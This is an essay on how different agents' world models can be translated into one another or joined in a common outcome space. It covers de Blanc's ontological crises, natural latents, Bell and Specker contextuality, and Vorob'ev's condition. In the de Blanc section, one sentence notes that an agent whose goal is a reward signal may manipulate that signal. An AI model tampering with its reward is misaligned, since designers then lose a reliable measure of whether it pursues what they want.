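Alice and Bob contradict each other about whether the chance of heads ever changes. Whether this is only a difference in wording depends on the length of the series. If the series never ends, the proportion of "heads" balls in Bob's urn approaches a limit, and every limit from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Given the limit, the results behave like tosses of a coin with that bias, so Bob can translate "the coin's bias" as "the limit the proportion approaches". If the series stops after two tosses, Bob's model contains no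 such limit, so nothing in it corresponds to the coin's bias.

Quine also held that translation is indeterminate. Darmstadter's *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief* summarises this as the claim that there are several equally legitimate ways to translate one natural language into another, and that the same sentence may come out true in one translation and false in another. The corresponding worry about two models is that several maps between them may work equally well but pair their states differently.

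*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1973) argues against the idea that people could have different conceptual schemes, or ways of organising experience. *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) explains that he associates a scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another, so people would have different schemes only if their languages could not be. He argues that different points of view make sense only if there is a common coordinate system on which to plot them, but that a common system means they are not as incomparable as the relativist claims.

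The example of Alice and Bob supports the first half of this argument. The toss results are their common coordinates, and without them we could not state that their predictions agree. The second half is weaker, because with only two tosses they still share all the results, but the bias in Alice's model has no translation into Bob's. A shared set of observations limits how far two models can differ, but does not make everything in them translatable.

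Davidson also rejects the idea that there is uninterpreted content for different schemes to organise. The formal methods discussed below don't answer this objection. Even "heads" is an interpretation of a sound, and Alice and Bob have to interpret the sound the same way before anyone can compare their models. Each method assumes that the agents already agree on something, but some methods assume more agreement than others.

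### De Blanc's maps between old and new states

An agent can also have to translate between its own old and new models. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2018, first released in 2011), de Blanc considers an agent whose goal refers to the states of its model. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If its designers give it a quantum model, which may not include atoms at all, the agent can no longer tell which states are good.

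One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own sensor readings, because the possible readings stay the same when the model changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for instance, maximises the values it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for what they want, and the agent may manipulate it.

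His own method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. The present state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state determines the probabilities of the sensor readings. The old and new models can have different hidden states, but they must have the same actions and readings. The method then has four steps:

1. Define a map φ from new states to old ones. It is probabilistic, so a new state may correspond to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3.
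2. Define a second probabilistic map, from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.
3. Choose the pair of maps that lets each model stand in for the other as accurately as possible.
4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by the probabilities in φ.

Step 3 needs a measure of accuracy. Let *T*₀ and *T*₁ be the tables of transition probabilities for some action in the old and new models, and let *A*₀ and *A*₁ be the tables of sensor readings. There are two ways to predict what the action will do in the new model. One can use *T*₁ directly, or one can translate the state into the old model, apply *T*₀ and translate the result back, which gives φ⁻¹*T*₀φ. The two predictions should be close. So should *T*₀ and φ*T*₁φ⁻¹, for predictions in the old model, and the readings should match too, with *A*₀φ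 close to *A*₁ and *A*₁φ⁻¹ close to *A*₀. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. The best maps minimise the total over all actions and readings. (The paper's displayed formula puts an extra map into the sensor terms, which makes the dimensions of the tables inconsistent, but its text describes the comparison correctly.)

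De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A program searched for the best maps from random starting points, and after ten runs the best φ was this:

| New cell | Corresponding old cell |
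|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about evenly |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

Under this map the new right end has utility 1 and every other cell has utility 0, which is the right result. This goal is easy to translate because both models have a sensor reading that occurs only at the right end. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in old cell 2, the five new cells would have utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, so the agent would treat the middle cell as about half as good as the second. The value 0.503 comes from the search for accurate predictions, and nothing in the agent's old goal makes it right for a cell the agent had never considered.

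The predictions aren't very accurate either. Suppose the agent is in new cell 2 and moves right, which takes it to new cell 3. The detour through the old model goes from new cell 2 to old cell 2, then to old cell 3, and from there to new cell 3 with probability 0.283 or new cell 4 with probability 0.715. These are the best maps the program found, but the old model's four cells can't reproduce the behavior of the new model's five.

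The search also found several local optima, which are pairs of maps that no small change improves. More computing power might show which is best, but not if several tie for best. Suppose both models include a sealed box whose contents are either red or blue and never change, and no sensor detects the colour. A map from red to red and blue to blue is perfect by de Blanc's measure, and so is a map that swaps the colours. He requires that only the structure of the models should matter, not the labels on their states, and the structure is the same either way. An agent that wants the contents to be red keeps its goal under one map and gets the opposite goal under the other, which is an example of the indeterminacy that Quine described.

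Adding a rule that prefers maps between states with the same name would work when a person has revised a model by hand, but the states in a model learned from data may not have names. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and leaves several problems open, including agents whose sensors or motors change, models that divide time into steps of different lengths, and continuous models.

### Natural latents

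De Blanc's method searches for a good translation between two given models. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask how an agent can guarantee that its concepts will translate into another agent's model, whatever that model is. They treat concepts as latent variables, which an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe.

In their set-up, Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to the possible values of two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the connection between the observables with a latent variable, and the two latents may be completely different. The theorem uses two conditions:

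- **Mediation:** given the value of the latent, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent. The latent accounts for everything that either observable reveals about the other.
- **Redundancy:** *X*₁ alone determines the value of the latent, and so does *X*₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is natural. For example, suppose two newspapers both correctly report whether the firm faces a lawsuit, and are otherwise unrelated. Whether there is a lawsuit is then a natural latent. Either paper reveals it, and a reader who already knows it learns nothing about one paper by reading the other.

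If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob could use that satisfies mediation. This is because *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine Alice's latent. Once we fix the value of Bob's latent, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, and a quantity that each of two independent variables determines must be constant. So fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's.

Natural latents are also the only latents with this guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, because *X*₂ gives no further information about *X*₁ once *X*₁ is known. He could use *X*₂ for the same reason. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's latent must be a function of each observable separately, which is the redundancy condition.

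If only Alice's latent is natural, the translation may go only one way. Bob's latent might be "who has sued the firm, if anyone", which determines whether there is a lawsuit, but Alice's latent doesn't determine who the plaintiff is. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

The guarantee weakens gradually if the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Let ε be the mediation error for Bob's latent, and suppose each observable leaves at most η bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Then Bob's latent leaves at most ε + 2η bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

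### Two thousand tosses and two

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the error bound with a coin like Alice's, for which every bias is equally likely at first. Carol tosses it in two batches of 1,000, which are the observables, and notes whether each batch has a majority of heads. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the tosses are independent given the bias. The majority result is almost redundant, because the two batches usually have the same majority. They can easily differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of ½. On average, knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. By the theorem, knowing the bias must then leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

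The same calculation gives a very different answer when each batch has only one toss, so that the batch's "majority" is the result of that toss. After one toss comes up heads, the other has a ⅔ probability of heads, which leaves 0.918 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty.

| | Two batches of 1,000 tosses | Two single tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about one majority, given the other batch | 0.058 bits | 0.918 bits |
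| The theorem's limit on uncertainty, given the bias | 0.12 bits | 1.84 bits |
| Actual uncertainty, given the bias | about 0.04 bits | 0.72 bits |

For single tosses, the theorem's limit is worthless, because a yes-or-no result never has more than 1 bit of uncertainty.

Two single tosses have no natural latent. All four combinations of results can occur, so the only variable that can be determined from either toss alone is a constant. A constant doesn't satisfy mediation, since the tosses are not independent. Alice can explain the tosses by a bias and Bob by what the urn contains after the first draw, but neither explanation determines the other. With batches of 1,000, the contents of Bob's urn after the first batch reveal the bias to within a few hundredths. So Alice's and Bob's concepts nearly translate into each other if the observations contain enough repeated evidence of the same thing.

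Two models of the same coin, each based on a different batch of 1,000 tosses, don't translate perfectly into each other. The majority result is nearly redundant, but it is a poor mediator. If the first batch has 700 heads, the second will probably have about 700 too, and knowing only that the first was mostly heads isn't enough to predict this. By a standard approximation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for about 0.94 of them. The exact bias mediates perfectly but isn't redundant, because 1,000 tosses can't reveal its tenth decimal place. Rounding the bias is a compromise, but coarse rounding leaves out some of the information the batches share, and with fine rounding the batches often indicate different values. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent between two batches of 500 rolls, but they offer this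 as an intuitive example, without a calculation.

The theorem is general about the latents Bob might use, but it requires him and Alice to make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ and to agree on which observations belong to which. It guarantees a translation for only one of Alice's latents, and the rest of her model may have none. A function from Bob's latent to Alice's may exist without either of them knowing it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

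### Agreement between competent agents

Two sufficiently competent agents in the same environment must also have similar models of it. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices are enough to estimate the environment's transition probabilities within a stated error. Both agents' models are therefore close to the truth, and so close to each other. For example, if each agent's choices yield an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability, the two estimates can differ by at most 0.2.

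The theorem requires a finite set of states that the agent fully observes, probabilities that don't change over time, and a sequence of actions leading from any state to any other. The agent must also have at least two actions and never choose at random.

To extract the probability *p* that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, an investigator gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. The agent must return to *s* and take action *a* a set number of times, say ten. At the start, it must commit to one of two outcomes, either that *s′* follows at most *r* times or that *s′* follows more than *r* times, and it succeeds if the outcome it chose occurs. In the version in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), each alternative requires a different opening action, so the investigator can tell from the agent's first action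 which one it has chosen.

Suppose *p* is 0.3. The chance of at most two transitions to *s′* in ten attempts is 0.38, and the chance of at most three is 0.65. An optimal agent therefore chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is 2 and "at most *r*" when *r* is 3. The investigator raises *r* from zero, sees the agent switch at 3 and estimates *p* as 3/10. An agent that only has to do half as well may choose the less likely alternative when *r* is 2 or 3, because the odds are fairly even, but not when *r* is 1 or 4, where the better alternative is more than five times as likely. This agent therefore switches at 2, 3 or 4. More attempts narrow the range of estimates of *p*, which is why skill at longer chains of sub-goals implies a more accurate model.

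Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer chains.

Cifuentes shows that simpler goals are enough. In one version, the agent chooses between a run of transitions to *s′* and a run of transitions elsewhere. If *p* is 0.3, a single transition to *s′* is less likely than three failures in a row (0.343) but more likely than four (0.240), so an optimal agent's choices in these two comparisons show that *p* is between about 0.28 and 0.32. Cifuentes also extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random, provided they do more than half as well as the best. An agent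 that only had to do half as well could toss a fair coin between the alternatives every time, and its choices would reveal nothing about *p*.

The theorem takes the list of states as given. The investigator states the goals in terms of *s* and *s′*, and the agent has to act on them. The theorem therefore cannot show that one agent divides the environment into cells and another into rooms. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they recover the environment's actual dynamics, not the model the agent uses to choose its actions. They note that the same procedure would recover the agent's own model if one assumed instead that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model.

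Cifuentes clarifies the role of the given states by dropping the assumption that the agent observes them. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because an optimal agent needs to know *p* only to decide which alternative to bet on. After the first move, it can wander at random and will eventually make all the required attempts without knowing when it has made them, so it can achieve the goal without realising it. The result fails if the goals refer to observations instead of hidden states, because an agent that always sees the same thing can be optimal while knowing nothing about the states behind it. It is an open question which transitions could still be recovered in that case. Competence therefore makes two agents agree about the probabilities of events that their goals already mention.

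### Minimal models of an interface

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) starts from the agent's observations and actions instead. It defines an interface as the probability of every sequence of observations for every sequence of actions. Its practical aim is to test AI systems in simulations that leave out anything the systems could never detect. Many models can produce the same interface, as Alice's and Bob's do, which raises the question of whether they all reduce to the same smallest model.

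The obvious way to shrink a model is to merge states that behave alike, a process called bisimulation. Two states can be merged if, whatever the agent does, they give the same probabilities for its next observation and for the next merged group, a condition similar to lumpability. Two models of the same environment can still differ after this merging. No two of Alice's states can be merged, because different biases give different predictions, and the same is true of Bob's urns. But her states never change and his change with every toss, so the two models cannot be isomorphic.

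Bisimulation can also leave a model with more states than it needs. Suppose a conjuror has a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin. A model of the tosses has one state for each coin and a third state, "not yet chosen", from which the first toss comes up either way with equal probability and every later toss repeats it. The three states give heads a probability of 1, 0 and ½, so bisimulation can't merge any two of them. But the third state is unnecessary, because its predictions are the average of the other two states' predictions. A model with only the two coin states, starting with an even chance of being in either, gives every sequence of tosses the same probability.

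Rosas and colleagues prove that allowing "probabilities" below zero makes it possible to remove all such redundancy. The resulting models can't be interpreted as sets of worlds or run as simulations, because a state can't occur a negative fraction of the time. For some interfaces, these generalised models are smaller than any model with ordinary probabilities.

A model is predictive if its states contain no information about future observations beyond what the past provides. Grouping together all histories that lead to the same predictions, whatever the agent does next, gives the unique smallest predictive model of an environment. Rosas and colleagues call this model the ε-transducer. They prove that merging all the states that behave alike makes any predictive model isomorphic to it.

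In the coin example, two histories lead to the same predictions if they contain the same numbers of heads and tails. Each state of the ε-transducer is therefore a pair of counts. Bob's urn records the same pair, since after *h* heads and *t* tails it contains *h* + 1 "heads" balls and *t* + 1 "tails" balls. Alice's model, which has a bias in place of the urn, isn't predictive, because the exact bias would reveal more about future tosses than any record of past ones. But her beliefs about the bias depend only on the same two counts, so each belief state she can reach corresponds to exactly one state of Bob's urn.

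Some of Alice's values also translate. Suppose she wants the bias to be above ½. After one head, she gives this a probability of ¾, and Bob can assign the same number to an urn with two "heads" balls and one "tails" ball. But he can't find a fact about that urn that makes her hope true or false.

The smallest predictive model may be much larger than the smallest model of any kind. If Alice knew that the bias was either ¼ or ¾, her model would need only two states. Her beliefs would depend on how many more heads than tails she had seen, since each extra head triples the odds in favour of ¾. That difference can be any whole number, so the ε-transducer has infinitely many states. A translation between two agents' beliefs therefore need not translate between the things those beliefs are about, and may not even involve the same number of possibilities.

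The result also requires both agents to have the same interface and to predict as well as that interface allows. If Bob could hear whether somebody was tossing a coin or reaching into an urn, he would have evidence Alice didn't have, and their beliefs would no longer have to correspond.

### Learned representations

Real agents seem to arrive at similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they hadn't already singled out most of the things a word might refer to. They also cite the practical success of merging separately trained neural networks, work that found apparently human-interpretable concepts inside networks, and a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues on the convergence of networks' internal representations. They conclude that convergence is largely the default.

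Findings about shared concepts depend on how researchers look for them. Researchers often train a probe, a small program that reads a chosen feature, such as the position of a piece in a board game, from a network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues observe that supervised probes assume a list of states in advance, and that it can be unclear whether the model of the environment is in the network, the probe or both. A successful probe shows that researchers can convert the network's activity into their own description of the environment, but the network may divide up the environment differently.

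*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) treats this distinction mathematically. It considers networks that learn by predicting their own representation of the next observation rather than the observation itself. In a theorem published earlier in 2026, Klindt and colleagues assumed that an environment's hidden variables are independent, follow normal distributions and change gradually at random. In that case, a network trained perfectly under suitable constraints recovers the hidden state, but only up to a rotation, so each learned variable may be a mixture of several real ones.

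Suppose the hidden variables are the positions of a cup, *c*, and a knife, *k*. A network might instead learn *u* = (*c* + *k*)/√2 and *v* = (*c* − *k*)/√2, which contain the same information and predict equally well. Because a rotated normal distribution looks the same as the original, no statistical test on the learned variables alone can reveal the mixing. But a robot that increased *u* by 1 to move only the cup would move both the cup and the knife by 0.71. To move only the cup, it would have to change *u* and *v* by the same amount.

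To separate the variables, Zheng and colleagues look at which parts of an observation each one affects. Suppose the cup's position and the knife's position each affect 100 pixels of an image, with 20 in common. The two true variables have 200 connections to pixels in total, while two mixed variables have 360, because each affects all 180 pixels. The method chooses the rotation with the fewest connections. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers each hidden variable, except for its sign and its place in the list, if no two variables affect exactly the same pixels and their effects don't cancel out when mixed. The method wouldn't separate the brightness and the tint of a room's only lamp if both affected every pixel. Zheng and colleagues also report that it improved the recovery of individual variables in synthetic data and in trained visual networks without making predictions worse.

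When two networks both meet the conditions of the earlier theorem, each has learned a rotation of the same hidden state, so a further rotation converts one network's representation into the other's. This rotation pairs each state or event in one model with exactly one in the other, even if no single variable in one network corresponds to a single variable in the other. In that sense, the networks represent the same worlds in different coordinates.

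But the theorem assumes that the two networks share the same possible worlds. Both observe the same process, which has a fixed number of hidden variables, and each network has exactly that many variables of its own. The firm's owner and the buyer don't meet this condition, because his model has a variable for the lawsuit and hers has one for the innovation. The two states of one model could be paired with the two states of the other, but no change of coordinates turns a belief about lawsuits into a belief about innovations. Evidence that two networks' representations converge on inputs both have received also doesn't show how either would represent a situation that neither has encountered. The evidence so far shows that agents can often translate between their descriptions of what they both model, but not that they have one outcome space.

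## Joining several agents' models in one space

Pairing each of the firm owner's two worlds with each of the buyer's gives the four worlds of the modeller's table. Mathematicians call this set of pairs a product space, and both agents' models are coarsenings of it. Any list of models has a product, so a common space is easy to build. A single probability distribution over that space that matches every agent's probabilities is harder to find, and sometimes none exists.

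### Models with no shared variable

A joint distribution gives each pair a probability, and summing over one agent's outcomes gives the other agent's own probabilities. *Functional Analysis* (2021) points out that multiplying the agents' separate probabilities always produces a joint distribution. If the owner gives a lawsuit a probability of ½ and the buyer gives an innovation a probability of ½, multiplying gives each pair ¼.

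Multiplying treats the lawsuit and the innovation as independent, but neither agent has an opinion about that. The probability of "both" could be anything from 0 to ½:

| World | Never both | Independent | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit only ($80) | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| Neither ($100) | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| Both ($100) | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| Innovation only ($120) | ½ | ¼ | 0 |

All three columns fit both agents' beliefs, and a share is worth $100 on average in each. But in the left column it is never worth exactly $100, and in the right column it always is. Somebody selling insurance against a fall in the price would need to know which column was right, and couldn't work that out from the two models.

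The product may also contain pairs that can't occur. If any lawsuit had to be over the innovation's patent, "lawsuit only" would be impossible and only the right column would remain. Neither agent could know this from their own model.

### Models that share a variable

Suppose now that both agents also think about a recession, and that each gives it a probability of ½. The owner thinks a lawsuit has a probability of 0.8 in a recession and 0.2 otherwise. The buyer thinks an innovation has a probability of 0.2 in a recession and 0.8 otherwise. If they gave the recession itself different probabilities, no single distribution could yield both models. For two models, agreement on what they share is also enough. One takes the recession's probability from either agent, the lawsuit's from the owner and the innovation's from the buyer, and makes the lawsuit and the innovation independent given the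 recession:

*P*(lawsuit, recession, innovation) = *P*(lawsuit, recession) × *P*(recession, innovation) / *P*(recession).

This gives 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.08 for the world where all three happen. The other worlds work the same way:

| | Both | Lawsuit only | Innovation only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| No recession | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Other joint distributions are also possible here, but fewer than before. The buyer gives "recession and innovation" only 0.1, and the owner gives "lawsuit without recession" only 0.1, so the probability of a lawsuit and an innovation together can't exceed 0.2. The construction gives 0.16. The two models together limit this probability even though neither agent has thought about how lawsuits and innovations are related.

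### Three bits that can't all differ

With three agents, agreement on everything they share may not be enough to join their models. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be bits. Alice models *x* and *y*, Bob models *y* and *z*, and Carol models *z* and *x*. Each agent thinks that each of their two bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the two always differ. Any two agents share one bit, and they agree on its probabilities.

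In two of the eight worlds, 000 and 111, no two bits differ, and in each of the other six exactly two of the three pairs differ. In any joint distribution, the probabilities that the pairs differ therefore add up to at most 2. The agents' probabilities add up to 3, so no joint distribution exists. The earlier construction can join Alice's model to Bob's, but it cannot then add Carol's. If *x* always differs from *y*, and *y* from *z*, then *x* always equals *z*, but in Carol's model they always differ.

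Less extreme beliefs can also rule out a joint distribution. If each agent thinks that their two bits differ with probability *d*, a joint distribution exists only when *d* is at most ⅔. At exactly ⅔, this distribution gives the six mixed worlds equal probabilities.

*Functional Analysis* presents Kellerer's general test for whether a joint distribution exists. By this test, finite models have a joint distribution unless somebody could make a sure profit by betting with the agents, each on their own variables and at odds they think fair. Alice, Bob and Carol would each pay $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if their two bits differ. Somebody who sold one to each of them would collect $3 and pay out at most $2. Nobody could find a mistake by checking any one of their models alone.

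The mathematician Ernst Specker published a parable with this structure in 1960, which Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman (2010), in *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer*, retell. A seer who doesn't want his daughter to marry shows each suitor three closed boxes and asks which of them contain a gem. Any answer marks at least two boxes alike, as both full or both empty. The seer has the suitor open two such boxes, and exactly one of them always contains a gem. A suitor who guessed at random should be right about the two boxes one time in four, but none ever is. (The daughter eventually opens two boxes that her favourite has marked differently, and marries him.)

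The eight worlds are still a common outcome space, and each agent's model is a coarsening of part of it. But each agent has ruled out the four worlds in which its own two bits are equal, and together the agents have ruled out all eight.

### Vorob'ev's condition

In the early 1960s, the mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev worked out which patterns of overlap are safe, meaning that any distributions that agree on their overlaps have a joint distribution. *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (Barbosa, 2014) gives a simple version of his condition. To apply it, one lists the variables in each agent's model and drops any list contained in another. One then deletes every variable that appears on only one list, and repeats both steps until nothing more can be removed. If no variables are left, the pattern is acyclic and therefore safe; otherwise it is unsafe.

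| Variables in the agents' models | Safe? |
|---|---|
| {lawsuit, recession}, {recession, innovation}, {innovation, fire} | yes |
| Any number of models that have one variable in common and nothing else | yes |
| {*x*, *y*}, {*y*, *z*}, {*z*, *x*} | no |
| {*x*, *y*}, {*y*, *z*}, {*z*, *x*}, {*x*, *y*, *z*} | yes |

In the top row, "lawsuit" and "fire" each appear on only one list. Deleting them leaves {recession} and {innovation}. Both lie inside the middle list, so the middle list's variables can then be deleted too. In the third row, every bit appears on two lists, so the procedure cannot start. The last row is safe because, if a fourth agent who models all three bits agrees with everyone else, that agent's own distribution is the joint distribution. No such agent could agree with Alice, Bob and Carol.

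The two-model construction explains why models that agree on their shared variables can always be joined when the pattern of sharing is acyclic. According to *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (2016), the agents in such a pattern can be ordered so that a single earlier model contains all the variables each new agent shares with the agents before them. We can then add the agents one at a time, making each new agent's other variables independent of those already included, given the shared ones. Carol can't join Alice and Bob this way, because she shares *x* with one of them and *z* with the other.

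Larger overlaps between agents' models don't guarantee that the models can be joined. Suppose each of four agents leaves out a different one of four bits. Each thinks its three bits contain an even number of 1s, with 000, 011, 101 and 110 equally likely. Any two agents share two bits and assign them the same probabilities. But the only world that fits all four models is 0000, so a joint model would have to give it probability 1, while each agent gives "all my bits are 0" a probability of ¼. *Possibilistic collapse and extremality of simplicial distributions* (2026) describes failures in patterns like this one, with a model for every set that leaves out one variable, as pivotal to the proof of Vorob'ev's theorem.

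An unsafe pattern doesn't always prevent the agents' models from fitting a single joint distribution. If Alice, Bob and Carol all modeled their bits as independent fair coin tosses, giving each world probability ⅛ would match all three models. The condition depends only on which variables the agents model, so one can check it without knowing their probabilities. The same condition applies to database tables, which list possible combinations without giving them probabilities, and *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) derives both results from a single theorem.

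### Quantum statistics

Quantum mechanics also predicts some statistics that agree on every overlap but have no joint distribution, so the three agents are not necessarily confused. Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, give a general treatment. They start with a set of measurements, the groups of measurements that can be performed together (called contexts), and a distribution over results for each context. A world assigns a result to every measurement. To look for a joint distribution, they treat the probability of each world as an unknown and write one equation for each observed probability. Any solution without negative numbers is a joint distribution. If no such solution exists, physicists call the statistics contextual.

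In their version of a result by the physicist John Bell, two experimenters each receive one of a pair of particles. One chooses between measurements *a* and *a′*, the other between *b* and *b′*, and each result is 0 or 1:

| Measurements | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| *a′* and *b* | ⅜ | ⅛ | ⅛ | ⅜ |
| *a* and *b′* | ⅜ | ⅛ | ⅛ | ⅜ |
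| *a′* and *b′* | ⅛ | ⅜ | ⅜ | ⅛ |

Every measurement gives 0 half the time, whatever the other experimenter chooses, so the overlaps agree. The worlds where *a* and *b* are both 0 must have a total probability of ½. In each of these worlds, *a′* is 1, *b′* is 1, or *a′* and *b′* are both 0. The second row gives a probability of ⅛ that *a′* is 1 while *b* is 0, the third row gives ⅛ that *b′* is 1 while *a* is 0, and the last row gives ⅛ that *a′* and *b′* are both 0. These add up to only ⅜, so no joint distribution exists. Experiments on entangled particles have repeatedly found statistics that no joint distribution can produce.

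Specker's example has no exact quantum counterpart. Liang and colleagues explain that if any two of a set of sharp (noise-free) quantum measurements can be performed together, then all of them can. Performing all three would reveal one of the eight worlds. This obstacle does not arise for five boxes in a ring if only neighbouring boxes can be opened together. In any one world, at most four of the five pairs of neighbours can have different contents, but quantum measurements can make neighbours differ more often than this limit allows.

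Abramsky and Brandenburger distinguish three degrees of failure. In Bell's table, only the probabilities conflict. Each result with a positive probability belongs to some world that all four rows allow. In the Hardy model, some possible result belongs to no such world. *a* and *b* can both be 0, but *a′* and *b* can't both be 0, and neither can *a* and *b′*. So whenever *a* and *b* are both 0, *a′* and *b′* must both be 1, which the model also rules out. In the most severe cases, which include the three bits, no world is allowed by every context. The second and third degrees would therefore also affect agents who only judge what is possible, without assigning probabilities.

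Abramsky and Brandenburger prove that if we allow negative "probabilities", the equations have a solution exactly when the overlaps agree. For the three bits, we can give ¼ to each of the six mixed worlds and −¼ each to 000 and 111. The total is 1, and each pair of bits differs with probability 1. As in Rosas and colleagues' generalised models, the negative numbers can't describe how often anything happens.

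Statistics averaged over enough particles always have a joint distribution. Barbosa considers an experimenter with two partners, each of whom can choose between two measurements, and averages the partners' statistics. The averaged statistics have a joint distribution even if the experimenter's statistics with one of the partners have none, because one partner can perform the first measurement while the other performs the second. The "average partner" can therefore perform both together, which makes the pattern of compatible measurements acyclic. With three measurements each, two partners are no longer enough. In general, a joint distribution is guaranteed if each site has at least as many particles as measurements to choose from, and everyday objects have far more.

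### Reports on one population

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol describe a million sealed envelopes, each with three bits written inside, and all three report the frequencies correctly. A joint distribution must then fit all three reports, because each of the eight combinations of bits occurs in some fraction of the envelopes. So if no joint distribution fits their models, at least one of them is wrong about the envelopes.

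This conclusion doesn't follow for Bell's table, because its four rows come from different runs of the experiment. In each run, the experimenters perform only one of the four pairs of measurements, so nobody observes all four results. The argument about envelopes would apply only if every run had four results waiting to be revealed, and if the choice of measurements neither changed them nor depended on them. The ticket seller also no longer has a sure profit, because only one ticket can be settled in each run.

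Accurate reports can lack a joint distribution even without quantum physics. Liang and colleagues mention that the seer could have a hidden mechanism under the table that moves gems in and out of the boxes. Three observers who each watched him open a different pair would correctly report that the boxes always differ, but whether the first box has a gem in it would depend on which other box he opens. The two observers who wrote "first box" would therefore have recorded different variables under the same name.

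An agent's beliefs needn't be accurate, so the lack of a joint distribution is often less interesting here than in physics. If two people disagree about the chance of a recession, no joint distribution matches both their beliefs, but they may still have exactly the same worlds in mind.

### Whether two models share a variable

Suppose the owner uses "recession" to mean six months of falling output, while the buyer uses it to mean a sharp rise in unemployment. The common space has eight worlds if we treat these as one variable and sixteen if we treat them as two.

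If the variables in different models are treated as separate, multiplying the agents' distributions always gives a joint distribution. For Alice, Bob and Carol, this means using six bits instead of three. But in every world that fits all three models, at least one bit has different values in two of them, so the separate copies can't all be the same variable. How the models overlap is therefore a substantive assumption, and both Vorob'ev's condition and the three-bit example depend on it.

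Ay and Löhr sketch how to compare the distinctions that two agents can draw. Each agent's surroundings include the other agent's sensors, memory and actions, so the two sets of surroundings overlap but aren't the same. Any distinction available to both agents concerns the overlap. Ay and Löhr add that, given a probability distribution, two different events, one distinguishable by each agent, can also be treated as the same if their intersection has probability one. Taken literally, this would make both events certain. The usual condition is that the probability of one event occurring without the other is zero.

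That condition already requires a joint distribution over both agents' events, which is what we were trying to build. An outsider with records of both output and unemployment could check how often the two kinds of recession coincide. The owner and the buyer can't check this from their models alone. (If the variables are latent, Wentworth and Lorell's conditions can sometimes establish that one is a function of the other.)

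### "I" and "here"

Two agents can also use the same words for different variables. Alice is in Oslo and Bob is in Cairo, and each has a model with the variable "it is raining here". If Alice gives it probability 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.01, merging the variables would make Alice and Bob seem to disagree. Replacing "here" with the names of the cities fixes this, provided each agent knows which city they are in.

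*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis 1979) describes a case where names don't help. Two gods know exactly which possible world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. But neither knows which of the two he is. An outcome space made of worlds can't represent this uncertainty, because only one world remains possible for each god.

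Lewis concludes that what an agent believes is a property it ascribes to itself, such as living on the tallest mountain, and not in general a set of worlds. Ordinary beliefs about the world also fit this account, since somebody who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. The same idea is often expressed using centred worlds, each a possible world paired with a position in it. The gods' one world then becomes two centred worlds, one for each mountain. A position must include a time as well as a place, because Lewis's insomniac can know everything about his night except what time it is now.

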